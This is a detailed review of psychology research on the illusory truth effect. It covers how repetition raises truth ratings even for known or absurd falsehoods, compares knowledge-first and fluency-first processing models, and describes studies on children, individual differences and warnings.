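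The error can also go in the opposite direction. Reading about Scottish skirts twice might remind 20 more hazy readers of the right answer. If they too would rate the statement 3.0, the average rating in the group that knows the answer rises from 2.1 to 2.25, even if repetition changed nobody's rating.

Fazio therefore measured knowledge before the experimental session. Participants still rated repeated falsehoods as truer than new ones when both contradicted what they knew. Testing knowledge first may remind people of the right answers, but that should weaken the effect. Because the effect still appeared, the order of the tasks is unlikely to explain the earlier results.

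### Children and adults

People may learn from experience that repeated claims tend to be true. To study how early they learn this, Fazio and Sherry tested 24 five-year-olds, 24 ten-year-olds and 32 adults in *The Effect of Repetition on Truth Judgments Across Development* (2020). They reasoned that even five-year-olds should show the effect if people pick up the link between repetition and truth without noticing, but that it should appear only later in childhood if the link takes deliberate reflection on one's own thinking.

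The statements were simple claims about nature at several levels of difficulty. Even the youngest children probably knew the answer to some of them, while others were obscure enough that the adults had to guess. Repetition raised truth judgments in all three age groups, and prior knowledge did not protect participants from the effect. In its account of the study, Vanderbilt University (2020) quotes Fazio as saying that children as young as five already use repetition as a cue. She adds that the habit is usually useful but causes trouble when the repeated statement is false, a view close to the rational account of the effect.

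The groups were small, which weakens the finding that knowledge gave no protection more than the finding that repetition works at every age. Repetition had an effect in each group, but the finding about knowledge rests on the absence of a difference, which is hard to establish with so few people. With 24 people, and a correlation of 0.5 between each person's two averages, an experiment has about four chances in five of detecting an effect of 0.6 standard deviations. Detecting that an effect is somewhat smaller for known statements than for unknown ones takes many more people. The study therefore shows that knowledge does not remove the effect, but knowledge could still have reduced it.

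### Plausible and implausible statements

Some false claims contradict what people know more than others do. Calling the Atlantic the largest ocean is close to the truth, since it is the second largest, but saying that an elephant can outrun a cheetah is absurd. In 2018, Pennycook, Cannon and Rand showed that repetition makes fake news headlines seem more accurate. They also tested absurd statements such as "The Earth is a perfect square", which participants rated as equally false whether they were new or repeated. This suggested that the effect does not extend to absurd claims.

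Fazio, Rand and Pennycook argued in 2019 that this null result could be misleading. They suggested that repetition may raise a person's inner sense of truth by the same amount for every statement, without changing their answers about statements that are obviously true or false. Someone whose confidence that the Earth is square rises from almost zero to slightly more will answer "false" both times. People already call an obviously true statement true, so repetition can't change that answer either. *Is Earth a Perfect Square?* (Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille, 2022) reports an experiment based on this argument.

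They simulated this with 100,000 imaginary participants. Each statement has a plausibility p, where 0.5 is the midpoint between false and true. A participant's impression of the statement varies around p following a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the participant answers "true" when the impression exceeds 0.5. Repetition adds a shift f. The chances of a "true" answer are then

P("true" when new) = Φ((p − 0.5) / σ)

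P("true" when repeated) = Φ((p + f − 0.5) / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The table works this out for a spread of 0.5 and a shift of 0.25 that is identical for every statement.

| Plausibility p | "True" answers when new | "True" answers when repeated | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 |
| 0 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15.0 |
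| 0.5 | 50.0% | 69.1% | 19.1 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 93.3% | 9.2 |
| 1.5 | 97.7% | 99.4% | 1.7 |

Repetition causes the same underlying shift in the participant every time, but the measured effect is nearly forty times as large for a statement of middling plausibility as for an absurd one. A researcher who tested only the top row would probably conclude that repetition has no effect on belief in absurd claims.

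The simulation also suggested a way to test whether the shift is the same at every level of plausibility. If it is, a plot of the observed effect against the share of "true" answers should peak at 50%. The peak should lie below 50% if repetition shifts implausible statements more, and above 50% if it shifts plausible statements more or acts mainly on those of middling plausibility.

The next experiment used 80 statements ranging from almost universally rejected to almost universally accepted, with eight for each tenth of the range. The eight least plausible had averaged between 1.02 and 1.11 in earlier testing, on a four-point scale where 1 meant "not at all accurate". First, 503 online participants rated how interesting 40 of the statements were. Immediately afterwards, they judged all 80 as true or not true. They called 52% of repeated statements true and 48% of new ones. The effect was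 largest for statements of middling plausibility, and the fitted curve peaked at 53%, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 59%. Since the interval includes 50%, Fazio, Rand and Pennycook concluded that the data were consistent with an equal boost for all statements.

The results were also consistent with no boost for absurd claims. If the shift is 0.1 for a statement at the midpoint of plausibility and falls to zero at plausibilities of 0 and 1, then with a spread of 0.5 the formulas put the peak at about 54%, well inside the interval. Plausibility was also averaged over participants, so a statement that most people reject may still seem possible to a few, and those few could produce any effect that appears. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook acknowledged this second problem and recommended measuring each person's own belief at the start.

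Public summaries have been less careful. FABBS (2020), an American federation of associations in the behavioural and brain sciences, quotes Fazio as saying that repetition increased belief in all statements, even extremely improbable ones. In the 2019 experiment, repetition produced no detectable increase in "true" answers to the most improbable statements. The increase for those statements was inferred from the model, and "belief" is a strong word for it because nearly everyone still answered "false".

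### A square Earth

Lacassagne and colleagues tested directly for this hidden shift, using a finer scale and more repetition. They took the 16 least plausible statements from the 2019 experiment, each of which at most a fifth of participants had called true. These included the claims that the Earth is square, that elephants run faster than cheetahs and that Benjamin Franklin lived 150 years. In the exposure phase, participants saw eight of the statements five times each and rated how interesting they were. Participants then judged all 16 on a scale from −50 ("definitely false") to 50 ("definitely true"). The analysis included 232 people living in the United States.

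Absurd claims received an average truth rating of −43.57 when new and −41.21 after being shown five times. The increase was statistically significant, with an effect size of 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.40). Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 means undecided, the average rose from 6.4 to 8.8.

The standardised effect makes this result look more typical than it is. Most people rate absurd claims near the bottom of the scale, so the ratings vary little and even a small rise is a fair-sized fraction of their standard deviation. The raw rise is 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than a third of the average in the Truth Effect Database. On a six-point scale, that would be about 0.12, from 1.32 to 1.44.

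Lacassagne and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that repetition raises the truth ratings of absurd falsehoods, but not that it makes people believe them. They say that participants "started giving credence" to the statements, but they also stress in their abstract that repetition did not make the statements look true.

Nobody has shown that further repetition eventually moves ratings of an absurd claim past the middle of the scale, although Fazio, Rand and Pennycook thought that even highly implausible falsehoods might slowly become more plausible. The evidence on plausible trivia gives little reason to expect such a shift, since the gains Hassan and Barber measured nearly stopped after nine showings.

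The rational account, which treats repetition as evidence, also predicts a small effect here. If the ratings are read as probabilities, five showings raised the odds that a claim was true by a factor of 1.4, or about 1.07 per showing. In the earlier example, a source that usually told the truth raised the odds by a factor of 4 per hearing. But these participants saw only absurd statements, so they had good reason to think the source worthless as evidence. The fluency account requires a separate explanation for the small effect, such as that people's knowledge overrides most of the feeling of ease.

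Lacassagne and colleagues changed both the number of showings and the scale, so they could not tell which change had revealed the effect. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* reports that a single earlier showing also raised the share of "true" answers to implausible falsehoods, though by less than for plausible ones (effect size 0.17, compared with 0.25). This suggests that five showings are not necessary if the experiment includes enough statements to detect a small change.

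Lacassagne and colleagues also found that 53% of individual participants rated the repeated statements higher, 28% rated them lower, and 19% showed no difference. The first group rated them 7.6 points higher on average, but still at −36, far on the false side. Those who showed no difference had rated almost every statement "definitely false", so any shift would have been invisible.

The 28% of participants with scores below zero are harder to interpret. Lacassagne and colleagues suggest that some people may take familiarity as a sign of falsehood when a list contains only nonsense, as Corneille and colleagues had found when they asked about fake news. They report that the drop in this group was significantly different from zero, but they had selected the group for having scores below zero, so the test could hardly have come out otherwise. Each score was also noisy because it rested on only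 eight repeated and eight new statements. If repetition had given every participant the same small rise and the remaining variation was normally distributed noise, about 38% of the scores would fall below zero. The observed figures therefore do not show that repetition lowered anyone's rating.

### Cognitive ability and thinking style

*Investigating the Robustness of the Illusory Truth Effect Across Individual Differences* (De keersmaecker, Dunning and colleagues, 2019) tested whether intelligent or reflective people are better at resisting the effect of repetition, in seven studies with 2,196 participants. Six studies used trivia statements, and the seventh used political headlines, half of them true and half fake.

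The predictions differed by trait. Intelligent people might show a larger effect because they take in and remember the first reading better. People with a strong need for closure, who want firm answers and dislike ambiguity, might rely on familiarity to decide quickly. People who trust their intuition might do the same, while analytic thinkers might question their first impression.

The researchers measured cognitive ability with a timed reasoning test in one study and a vocabulary test in two others. They measured need for closure and thinking style with questionnaires, and gave some participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. For each participant, they subtracted the average judgment of new statements from that of repeated ones and correlated this difference with each trait.

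Repetition raised perceived truth in every study, but no trait was consistently related to the size of the effect. For each measure, the table gives the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the results are if the trait is unrelated to the effect than if it is related.

| Trait | Measure | Studies | Bayes factor in favour of no relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | Reasoning or vocabulary test | 3 | 21.0 |
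| Need for closure | Questionnaire | 1 | 10.5 |
| Intuitive thinking | Preference for intuition | 2 | 15.3 |
| Intuitive thinking | Experiential thinking | 4 | 10.6 |
| Analytic thinking | Preference for deliberation | 2 | 6.5 |
| Analytic thinking | Rational thinking | 4 | 21.0 |
| Analytic thinking | Cognitive Reflection Test | 3 | 7.8 |

A few studies did find a relationship. Self-reported rational thinking was associated with a larger effect in one study and a smaller one in the next, as one would expect from chance.

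These results are good evidence against a large relationship, at least for the traits measured in several studies, but smaller ones are harder to rule out. In four of the seven studies, each person's score came from ten repeated and ten new statements, and noisy scores make correlations look weaker. If only 30% of the variation in these scores reflected real differences between people, and the trait test had a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as about 0.15. A study of 200 people could easily miss that, though the pooled analysis of cognitive ability, with 606 people, would probably have detected it.

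De keersmaecker and colleagues did not directly test whether clever people are safer from claims they know to be false. Their trivia, such as whether *Othello* was Verdi's last opera, was mostly beyond what participants knew, and analytic thinking helps little when a reader has no relevant knowledge to retrieve. The headline study comes closer, because readers could often judge a headline by its plausibility, and there too the Cognitive Reflection Test did not predict the effect. The effect was small (0.17). Repeated headlines averaged 2.01 on a four-point scale and new ones 1.92, both on the inaccurate side.

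*Truthiness, the illusory truth effect, and the role of need for cognition* (2020) reports some evidence from five experiments that need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, is related to the illusory truth effect, but only when participants had received no warning.

Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) note that people tend to underestimate how much repetition affects their own judgments of truth. A reader who is confident that they know better may correctly reject a repeated claim but still rate it as slightly more true than they would have on a first reading.

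## Does familiarity override knowledge, or act only where knowledge fails?

Repetition makes a statement seem slightly truer even to people who know it is false. People might search their memory first and rely on familiarity only when the search fails, or familiarity might sometimes settle the answer before they search. Teaching people the facts should protect them if memory comes first, but if familiarity comes first, they can know the facts and still not use them. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues modeled both possibilities mathematically and concluded that familiarity can come first. Two papers, published in December 2025 and January 2026, tested that claim again and reached different conclusions.

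### Two orders of events

Both models are multinomial processing trees, which explain how often people give each answer in terms of the probabilities of hidden mental steps. With probability K, the reader retrieves relevant knowledge and answers correctly. With probability F, the reader relies on fluency, the ease of processing the statement, and answers "true". If neither happens, the reader guesses, choosing "true" with probability G.

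In the knowledge-first model, the reader searches memory, turns to fluency only if the search fails, and guesses only if fluency gives no answer either. The reader therefore calls a false statement true with probability

P("true") = (1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G]

In the fluency-first model, fluency has the first chance to decide, and the reader searches memory only if it does not:

P("true") = F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

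Suppose readers can usually tell that a statement is false, so K is 0.8, and that G is 0.5. Repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.2. The table shows the share of "true" answers for this statement and for a true statement of the same difficulty.

| Statement | Model | New (F = 0.1) | Repeated (F = 0.2) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | Knowledge first | 11% | 12% | 1 |
| False | Fluency first | 19% | 28% | 9 |
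| True | Knowledge first | 91% | 92% | 1 |
| True | Fluency first | 91% | 92% | 1 |

The models make the same predictions about true statements for all values of K, F and G. In both, a reader calls a true statement false only if no knowledge comes to mind, fluency does not decide and the guess is "false". The probability of all three is (1 − K)(1 − F)(1 − G) in either order.

For false statements, the two models' predicted gains differ by K times the rise in F, which is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 points, in the example. The difference shrinks to 2.5 points when K is 0.25, and to zero when nobody knows the answer. A study can therefore distinguish the models only by using statements that readers firmly know to be false.

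Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, describe the same contrast in terms of accuracy. A simple measure of accuracy is the share of true statements that people call true minus the share of false statements that they call true. In the knowledge-first model this difference equals K, so it stays at 80 points in the example after repetition. People become more likely to call statements true, but they are no worse at telling true from false. In the fluency-first model the difference is (1 − F)K, and repetition lowers it from 72 points to 64.

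### The comparison in 2015

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues fitted both models to the true-or-false answers from their second experiment. According to *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models*, which reanalyses the data, 39 participants judged 176 statements. Half were true, half were likely to be known and half were repeated. Combining these gives eight kinds of statement.

Each model had five adjustable values: one K for known statements and one for unknown, one F for new statements and one for repeated, and a single G. These had to fit eight observed shares of "true" answers. Unlike the knowledge-first model, the fluency-first model came close to all eight. Fazio and Sherry's study of children and adults and a 2020 experiment on warnings by Calio, Nadarevic and Musch also favoured the fluency-first model.

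Both models in the comparison used the same K for true and false statements, which assumes that rejecting a known falsehood is no harder than recognising a known truth.

### Two faults in the knowledge-first model

Anat Shechter and Karl Christoph Klauer published *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* in December 2025. Their first objection is that the original knowledge-first model was not identifiable, meaning that different values of F and G give exactly the same predictions.

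In the example, when knowledge fails, the knowledge-first model has readers answer "true" with probability F + (1 − F)G, which is 0.55 for new statements and 0.60 for repeated ones. Those two numbers fit a G of 0.5 with F rising from 0.1 to 0.2, but also a G of 0.4 with F rising from 0.25 to 0.33, or a G of 0.55 with F rising from 0 to 0.11. Because two numbers cannot determine three unknowns (G and the two values of F), an experiment of this kind cannot show how much of the answer was fluency and how much was guessing.

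Shechter and Klauer fixed the fault by merging guessing and baseline fluency into one value and adding a boost for repeated statements. Schmidt and Heck, who found the same fault, set F to zero for new statements. The two fixes give identical equations.

This fault makes the estimates of F and G meaningless, but it can't explain why the knowledge-first model fitted badly, because all the equivalent combinations predict the same answers. The assumption of equal knowledge is a more likely cause. Shechter and Klauer argue that a true statement is a better prompt for memory than a false one, because it resembles what the reader has stored. Someone who reads that Scots wear a kilt finds a match at once, but someone who reads that they wear a sari has to recall the kilt and then notice the conflict. Schmidt and Heck add that some falsehoods are easier to reject than others. For example, more people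 would accept that the Atlantic is the largest ocean than that the Mediterranean is.

The knowledge-first model fitted the 2015 data well when Schmidt and Heck gave it separate K values for truths and falsehoods. They estimated K at 0.68 for known truths but only 0.26 for known falsehoods, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.48. Under this model, participants used their knowledge for about a quarter of the falsehoods they supposedly knew. When K is that low, the two models make nearly the same predictions.

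Shechter and Klauer suspect the same weakness in the 2015 materials. A falsehood counted as "known" there if 60% of people in an earlier sample had answered correctly, so many participants may have been unsure about it. The individual knowledge check showed participants the right and wrong answers side by side, and choosing between them is easier than spotting an error in a single sentence. Passing the check does not show that the knowledge came to mind when they judged the statement.

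But the low K for falsehoods depends on the model used to interpret the answers. In the fluency-first model, people accept more falsehoods because they rely on fluency before they consult their knowledge, so no difference in knowledge is necessary. The same answers can therefore come from readers who failed to retrieve a fact or from readers who never tried to.

Shechter and Klauer then reanalysed seven data sets from six papers published between 2015 and 2020. The original fluency-first model usually fitted better than the original knowledge-first one, but most of that advantage disappeared once they repaired the knowledge-first model. The Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra adjustable values, clearly favoured fluency first for Fazio and Sherry's data and knowledge first for the 2019 experiment by Fazio, Rand and Pennycook on plausible and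 implausible statements. Neither model was better overall, so these data do not establish whether fluency or knowledge comes first.

### Absurd falsehoods and helpful hints

Shechter and Klauer therefore designed an experiment around falsehoods that almost nobody would accept. They assembled 120 sets of similar statements, each with a truth, a plausible falsehood and an implausible falsehood. They took the truths and plausible falsehoods from earlier studies, wrote the implausible ones themselves, and checked the plausibility of all three kinds on a separate sample. The 198 participants rated 60 statements for interest and then judged 120 as true or false. Nobody saw more than one statement from the same set.

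Repetition raised "true" answers least for implausible falsehoods, where K is highest, whereas a fluency-first model predicts the largest increase there. The effect was 0.37 standard deviations for truths, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for implausible ones. The fluency-first model fitted badly, even after Shechter and Klauer let implausible statements start out less fluent and gain less fluency from repetition. The repaired knowledge-first model fitted almost perfectly.

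That fit is less impressive than it sounds, because the knowledge-first model used five adjustable values to match only six observed shares, leaving one degree of freedom. The fluency-first model did fail the same sort of test, which counts against it. The differences between the three effects are also uncertain. The intervals for the effects overlap heavily (0.22 to 0.51, 0.10 to 0.39 and 0.02 to 0.31), and the test for whether repetition worked differently across the three kinds of statement gave p = 0.022. Shechter and Klauer also acknowledge that absurd statements may have led participants to guess what the researchers were looking for.

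A small effect remained for implausible falsehoods (p = 0.021), so the experiment does not show that knowledge gives complete protection. This is consistent with the knowledge-first model, because K stands for retrieving a fact on a particular occasion, not for having it in memory. If someone knows that the Atlantic is not the largest ocean but does not think of it while reading, the model counts this as a failure of knowledge. The model therefore allows for what Fazio, Brashier and colleagues call knowledge neglect, but it rules out the possibility that repetition itself makes neglect more common.

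A second experiment used the same statements but varied how easily participants could recall the relevant fact. The participants, 126 University of Freiburg students, saw a hint before each statement. For the false statement "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine", the helpful hint was that helicopters require fuel while gliders do not. The other hints concerned unrelated topics, such as the inventor of the first successful steam engine. Helpful hints made participants much better at telling true from false.

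The fluency-first model again fitted far worse than the knowledge-first model (G² = 47.1 against 13.1, where zero is a perfect fit). But the knowledge-first model did not fit either. Its p-value was 0.001, below the 0.01 threshold that Schmidt and Heck use for rejecting a model because large samples expose even trivial errors in it.

Both models failed because they predict that repetition will raise "true" answers at least as much for falsehoods as for truths. In the experiment, repetition clearly raised "true" answers for truths (0.50) but hardly at all for falsehoods (0.14, with an interval that includes zero). The fluency-first model was further from the data because it predicts a larger gap in favour of falsehoods. This supports the knowledge-first model, but less strongly than a good fit would.

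If a helpful hint raises K from 0.5 to 0.8, with G and F as in the earlier example, the gain from repetition in the knowledge-first model should shrink from 2.5 points to 1 point for both truths and falsehoods. In the fluency-first model, the gain should shrink for truths but grow from 7.5 to 9 points for falsehoods. Shechter and Klauer found that the hints clearly helped people use what they knew, but the illusory truth effect neither shrank nor grew significantly. This is also hard to reconcile with the idea that familiarity acts only where knowledge fails.

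### Paying for correct answers

Schmidt and Heck tested the models differently, in three experiments with 170, 208 and 240 German speakers. They used 96 trivia statements. People in an earlier study had judged half of these correctly 89% of the time and the other half 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Participants rated 36 statements for interest, solved an unrelated puzzle and then judged 72 statements as true or false.

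Before the test phase, one group was told that 70% of the statements were true and another that only 30% were. This should change how readily people guess "true" without changing what they know. It also doubles the number of observed shares, from eight to sixteen, so each model has more chances to fail. The first experiment did not pay for correct answers, and the information made little difference. The second offered a bonus of up to 50% of the basic fee and gave feedback after every 12 statements. The third raised the maximum bonus to 150% of the basic fee and told the groups that 75% or 25% of the statements were true.

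The table gives the p-value of each model's misfit, where a low value means that the model fits poorly. Schmidt and Heck calculated these values from all participants' pooled answers. The last column gives the best model when they allowed each person their own K, F and G.

| Experiment | Knowledge first, same K for truths and falsehoods | Knowledge first, separate K | Fluency first | Best model when people may differ |
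|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.278 | 0.443 | 0.517 | Knowledge first, separate K |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.138 | Knowledge first, separate K |
| 3 | < 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.334 | Fluency first |

The original knowledge-first model, with one K for truths and falsehoods, failed in the second and third experiments. The version with separate values narrowly passed at the 1% threshold. For the pooled answers, the Bayesian information criterion favoured fluency first in all three experiments. The analysis of individuals favoured knowledge first in two, which matters because pooling can distort results when people differ.

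Schmidt and Heck conclude cautiously that repetition can affect judgments even when knowledge is available, but they don't reject the knowledge-first model with separate K values. The comparison was slightly uneven because they couldn't give the fluency-first model separate K values. With that model, they couldn't tell from the data whether a drop in accuracy came from weaker knowledge of falsehoods or from fluency.

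Schmidt and Heck's published estimates for the third experiment allow a direct comparison of the models' predictions for known falsehoods. The observed shares below are averages across participants.

| Share of known falsehoods called true | New, told 25% true | Repeated, told 25% true | New, told 75% true | Repeated, told 75% true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 19.2% | 25.3% | 29.2% | 43.9% |
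| Knowledge first, separate K | 21.3% | 25.1% | 30.7% | 39.4% |
| Fluency first | 18.8% | 25.2% | 26.1% | 45.6% |

The fluency-first model is almost exactly right for people who expected mostly falsehoods. Among people who expected mostly truths, repetition added 14.7 points, about midway between the knowledge-first model's prediction of 8.7 and the fluency-first model's prediction of 19.5.

The observed figures matter more than the choice of model. When people expected most statements to be true, they called 44% of repeated known falsehoods true, compared with 29% of new ones, even though they could earn money for accuracy and usually knew the facts. Telling people to expect truths also made them accept more of the new falsehoods, but much of the difference between the groups appeared only after repetition.

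The information about how many statements were true should have affected only G, but it also changed F, which is a problem for both models. In the fluency-first model, F for repeated statements was 0.08 in the group that expected 25% of statements to be true and 0.26 in the group that expected 75%. The second experiment gave similar estimates (0.05 and 0.22), and the knowledge-first model's estimates changed in the same way. An expectation about the list can't change how easy a sentence is to read, so F must include something besides ease, such as how much weight readers choose to give that ease. Schmidt and Heck therefore decline to treat F as a measure of fluency.

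The rational account offers one explanation for the change, since it predicts that people rely on repetition more when they expect most statements to be true. But it also predicts that repetition lowers belief when most statements are false, and repetition still slightly increased "true" answers in the group that expected mostly false statements.

### Where the two teams agree and disagree

Both teams hold that the original knowledge-first model was faulty, that people use their knowledge less readily when judging false statements than true ones, and that a corrected knowledge-first model can account for the 2015 data. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues' modelling result therefore no longer settles whether people consult knowledge or familiarity first. Their behavioural finding, that repetition raises belief in known falsehoods, does not depend on either model. Fazio's group does not appear to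 have published a reply to either paper.

The teams disagree about which model fits new data best, largely because their participants answered differently. Any model that reproduces one team's pattern will have trouble with the other's. In Shechter and Klauer's experiments, repetition had a larger effect on truths than on falsehoods. In Schmidt and Heck's, it added more "true" answers to known falsehoods than to known truths in five of the six groups. In their first experiment, for instance, in the group told to expect 30% truths, repetition raised the share of statements called true from 15% to 25% for known falsehoods but only from 71% to 75% for known truths.

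The materials may explain part of this conflict. Some of Shechter and Klauer's falsehoods were so absurd that few people would accept them, whereas 15% to 29% of readers accepted Schmidt and Heck's known falsehoods at first sight. Age is an unlikely explanation, because it should have pushed the results the other way. Schmidt and Heck cite a 2017 study by Brashier and colleagues in which older adults relied more on their knowledge and resisted repeated known falsehoods better, which fits the knowledge-first model. The average age was about 50 in Schmidt and Heck's samples and 23 in Shechter and Klauer's Freiburg experiment.

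### Hurrying the judgment

If searching memory takes longer than sensing that a sentence is easy to read, time pressure offers another test of which people rely on first. Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann (2021), in *Judging fast and slow*, expected time pressure to strengthen the illusory truth effect by limiting the search, but it did not do so in three experiments.

Their prediction follows directly from the knowledge-first model, where lowering K from 0.8 to 0.5 in the earlier example raises the gain from repetition from 1 point to 2.5. In the fluency-first model, the same change raises the gain for truths and lowers it for falsehoods, and with G at 0.5 the average over both stays at 5 points. A null result therefore fits the fluency-first model somewhat better, but it is weak evidence, because time pressure may also have changed how much people relied on fluency, and time pressure can't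 suppress knowledge that participants never had.

### Weighing knowledge and familiarity together

Both trees assume that a reader judges a claim by knowledge, fluency or a guess, and that the first one used excludes the rest. People might instead combine what they know with how familiar the claim feels, in which case neither has to come first. The 2019 simulation by Fazio, Rand and Pennycook works this way, with repetition adding a fixed amount to a statement's plausibility.

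In *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) turned that simulation into a Bayesian statistical model and compared four versions of it on data from two earlier studies. They found that the effect is usually larger for ambiguous statements, as the simulation predicts.

In Shechter and Klauer's first experiment, the fluency-first tree failed even when absurd falsehoods could differ from the other statements in fluency. This favours knowledge first over fluency first, but readers might instead add knowledge and familiarity together. They would then also say "false" to an absurd claim nearly every time, so the small effect for absurd falsehoods does not show that knowledge comes first.

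Simple addition does not fully explain Schmidt and Heck's data either. In the third experiment, among people who expected 75% of the statements to be true, converting the answers to positions on a standard bell curve shows that repetition moved known falsehoods by 0.39 standard deviations and known truths by 0.28. If repetition added the same amount to every statement, the two shifts should be equal. The difference is modest and comes from averages over many people, but it is in the direction the fluency-first model predicts.

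People may also differ in which process they use. Schmidt and Heck propose a model in which some participants check their knowledge first and others go by fluency first, with age helping to predict who does which. Their pooled and individual analyses differed, which gives some reason to try this model. If such a mixture exists, how well a single order fits everyone would depend on who took part.

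## Warnings given before reading and before judging

In two of Schmidt and Heck's experiments, people relied on repetition more when they expected most of the statements to be true. If people can adjust how much they rely on it, a warning might protect them. In the simplest warning, researchers tell participants that some or half of the statements are false. In a fuller one, they explain that repetition makes statements seem true and ask participants to resist it. Some researchers have also told participants to do this by checking whether a statement has already appeared in the experiment.

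A warning given before the exposure phase can change how people read a claim and what they remember about it. If the warning comes after they have read the claim but before the test phase, it can change only how they use that memory and the feeling of ease the claim now gives them.

### Telling readers that some statements are false

Many experiments include a simple warning in their routine instructions that the statements may be true or false. Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020), in *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, point out that false claims outside the laboratory rarely come with such a warning. They suspected that experiments that include it underestimate the illusory truth effect in everyday life.

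In the first experiment, 220 students read 36 trivia claims for five seconds each. Half were false, such as "The mouth of a sea urchin is on its top". Before reading, 107 of the students were told that half of the claims were true and half false, and the other 113 were not. Three to six days later, everyone rated the truth of the same 36 claims and 36 new ones on a six-point scale, without further warning. Unwarned students rated repeated claims about 0.82 points higher than new ones, compared with about 0.36 points higher for warned students.

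The second experiment, with 282 online workers, shortened the delay to twenty minutes and added a group warned only before the test phase. In the third, all 404 participants received a warning before the test phase, and half also received one before exposure. The table shows the share of claims that participants rated on the "true" side of the scale.

| Experiment | Warning | New claims rated true | Repeated claims rated true | Gain in percentage points | Effect size (d) |
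|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 51.2% | 70.1% | 18.9 | 1.31 |
| 1 | Before exposure | 51.3% | 60.2% | 8.9 | 0.70 |
| 2 | None | 47.9% | 78.5% | 30.6 | 1.70 |
| 2 | Before test only | 45.9% | 80.4% | 34.5 | 1.85 |
| 2 | Before exposure and before test | 52.9% | 65.1% | 12.2 | 0.72 |
| 3 | Before test only | 48.9% | 75.9% | 27.0 | 1.47 |
| 3 | Before exposure and before test | 50.3% | 61.0% | 10.7 | 0.64 |

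Across the three experiments, the effect was 1.42 without a warning, 1.55 with a warning only before the test and 0.68 with a warning before exposure. The early warning cut the effect by more than half, while the late one made no detectable difference. In the first experiment, the early warning still worked days later without a reminder. In the third, it made no difference whether participants heard that "some" or "half" of the claims were false.

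Warned participants rated new claims about the same as everyone else, so the warning did not make them more sceptical of everything in the test phase. It lowered only their ratings of claims they had read after the warning. Jalbert and colleagues attribute this to more critical reading. In their account, people who expect falsehoods hesitate to store a claim as true, whereas people warned later must correct claims they have already accepted. The researchers add that asking people to rate truth already suggests to them that some claims may be false, so a late warning adds little.

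More critical reading did not make participants more accurate. Jalbert and colleagues used signal detection analysis, which measures the ability to tell true claims from false ones separately from a general tendency to say "true". Early warnings did not reliably improve that ability in any experiment, and in one comparison warned participants were slightly worse at it for repeated claims. The warnings therefore lowered belief in repeated truths as well as repeated falsehoods. This is unsurprising, because Jalbert and colleagues chose claims whose truth people could only guess, so a critical reader had little to check them against.

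The rational account has trouble explaining why the timing of a warning matters. If a source is wrong as often as it is right, repetition is no evidence that a claim is true, so people told that half of the claims are false should ignore it, whether they are told before or after reading. Yet participants warned only before the test phase showed as large an effect as those who were never warned. Perhaps participants had assumed from the start that half of the claims were false, since those who were not warned accepted about half of the new claims, but then repetition should not have swayed them either. Defenders of the account would have to say that people bring a habit of trusting repeated claims from everyday life and that a line of instructions does little to change it.

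Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani (2026), in *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect*, ran three online experiments with obscure trivia. In the first, warning participants that half of the statements were false reduced the effect by lowering the ratings of repeated statements, while the ratings of new ones did not change. They attribute this to scepticism during the first reading.

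In their second experiment, Navarrete and colleagues tested whether the surrounding statements could have a similar influence. All participants received the warning, but some saw the obscure statements among blatantly true ones and others among blatantly false ones. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, participants found the obscure statements more credible among the blatantly true ones. This applied to both repeated and new statements, and the third experiment produced the same result without a warning. Obvious falsehoods nearby therefore seem to lower trust in the whole list, whereas a warning reduces the extra credibility that comes from repetition. This makes obvious falsehoods a poor substitute for a warning, because a reader who trusts everything less can still trust repeated claims more than new ones.

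### Explaining the effect to readers

Jalbert and colleagues told everyone in their experiments, before the test phase, that they had already seen half of the claims, but did not tell them that repetition makes claims seem truer. Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2017), in *Unveiling the truth*, explained this effect to participants and asked them to prevent it.

In their first experiment, Nadarevic and Aßfalg also told warned participants to consider whether each statement had already appeared in the experiment. The warning did not significantly reduce the effect. In the second, they added reminders and control questions to make sure that participants had understood the warning. This time the warning reduced the effect without eliminating it. In a German dissertation, *Untersuchungen zur zeitlichen Stabilität und zur Vermeidbarkeit der Wahrheitsillusion*, Calio (2019) summarises the two experiments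 more favourably, describing the effect as less than half as large in warned participants.

The first experiment may have failed because some participants misread or forgot the instructions, which would be a mundane explanation for why late warnings are weak. Schmidt and Heck's results also suggest this, since telling participants how many statements were true had more effect when payment and feedback reinforced it. A late instruction seems to need some reinforcement before people act on it.

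Calio then tested whether people had simply lacked a reason to try. The experiment, which appears to be the one Calio, Nadarevic and Musch published in 2020, had 167 participants recruited on the university campus in Düsseldorf. They sorted statements by topic and then judged repeated and new statements as true or false. Immediately before the true-or-false task, Calio told half of them about the illusory truth effect and asked them to prevent it. The ten most accurate participants would each win €30. Finally, everyone answered a question about each statement, such as where Marie Antoinette was born ("Austria", "Hungary" or "I don't know").

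The effect was 0.57 without the warning and 0.27 with it. Each figure is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of participants' differences, which equals d when participants' two averages correlate at 0.5. The warning removed about half of the effect, and the rest was still statistically significant.

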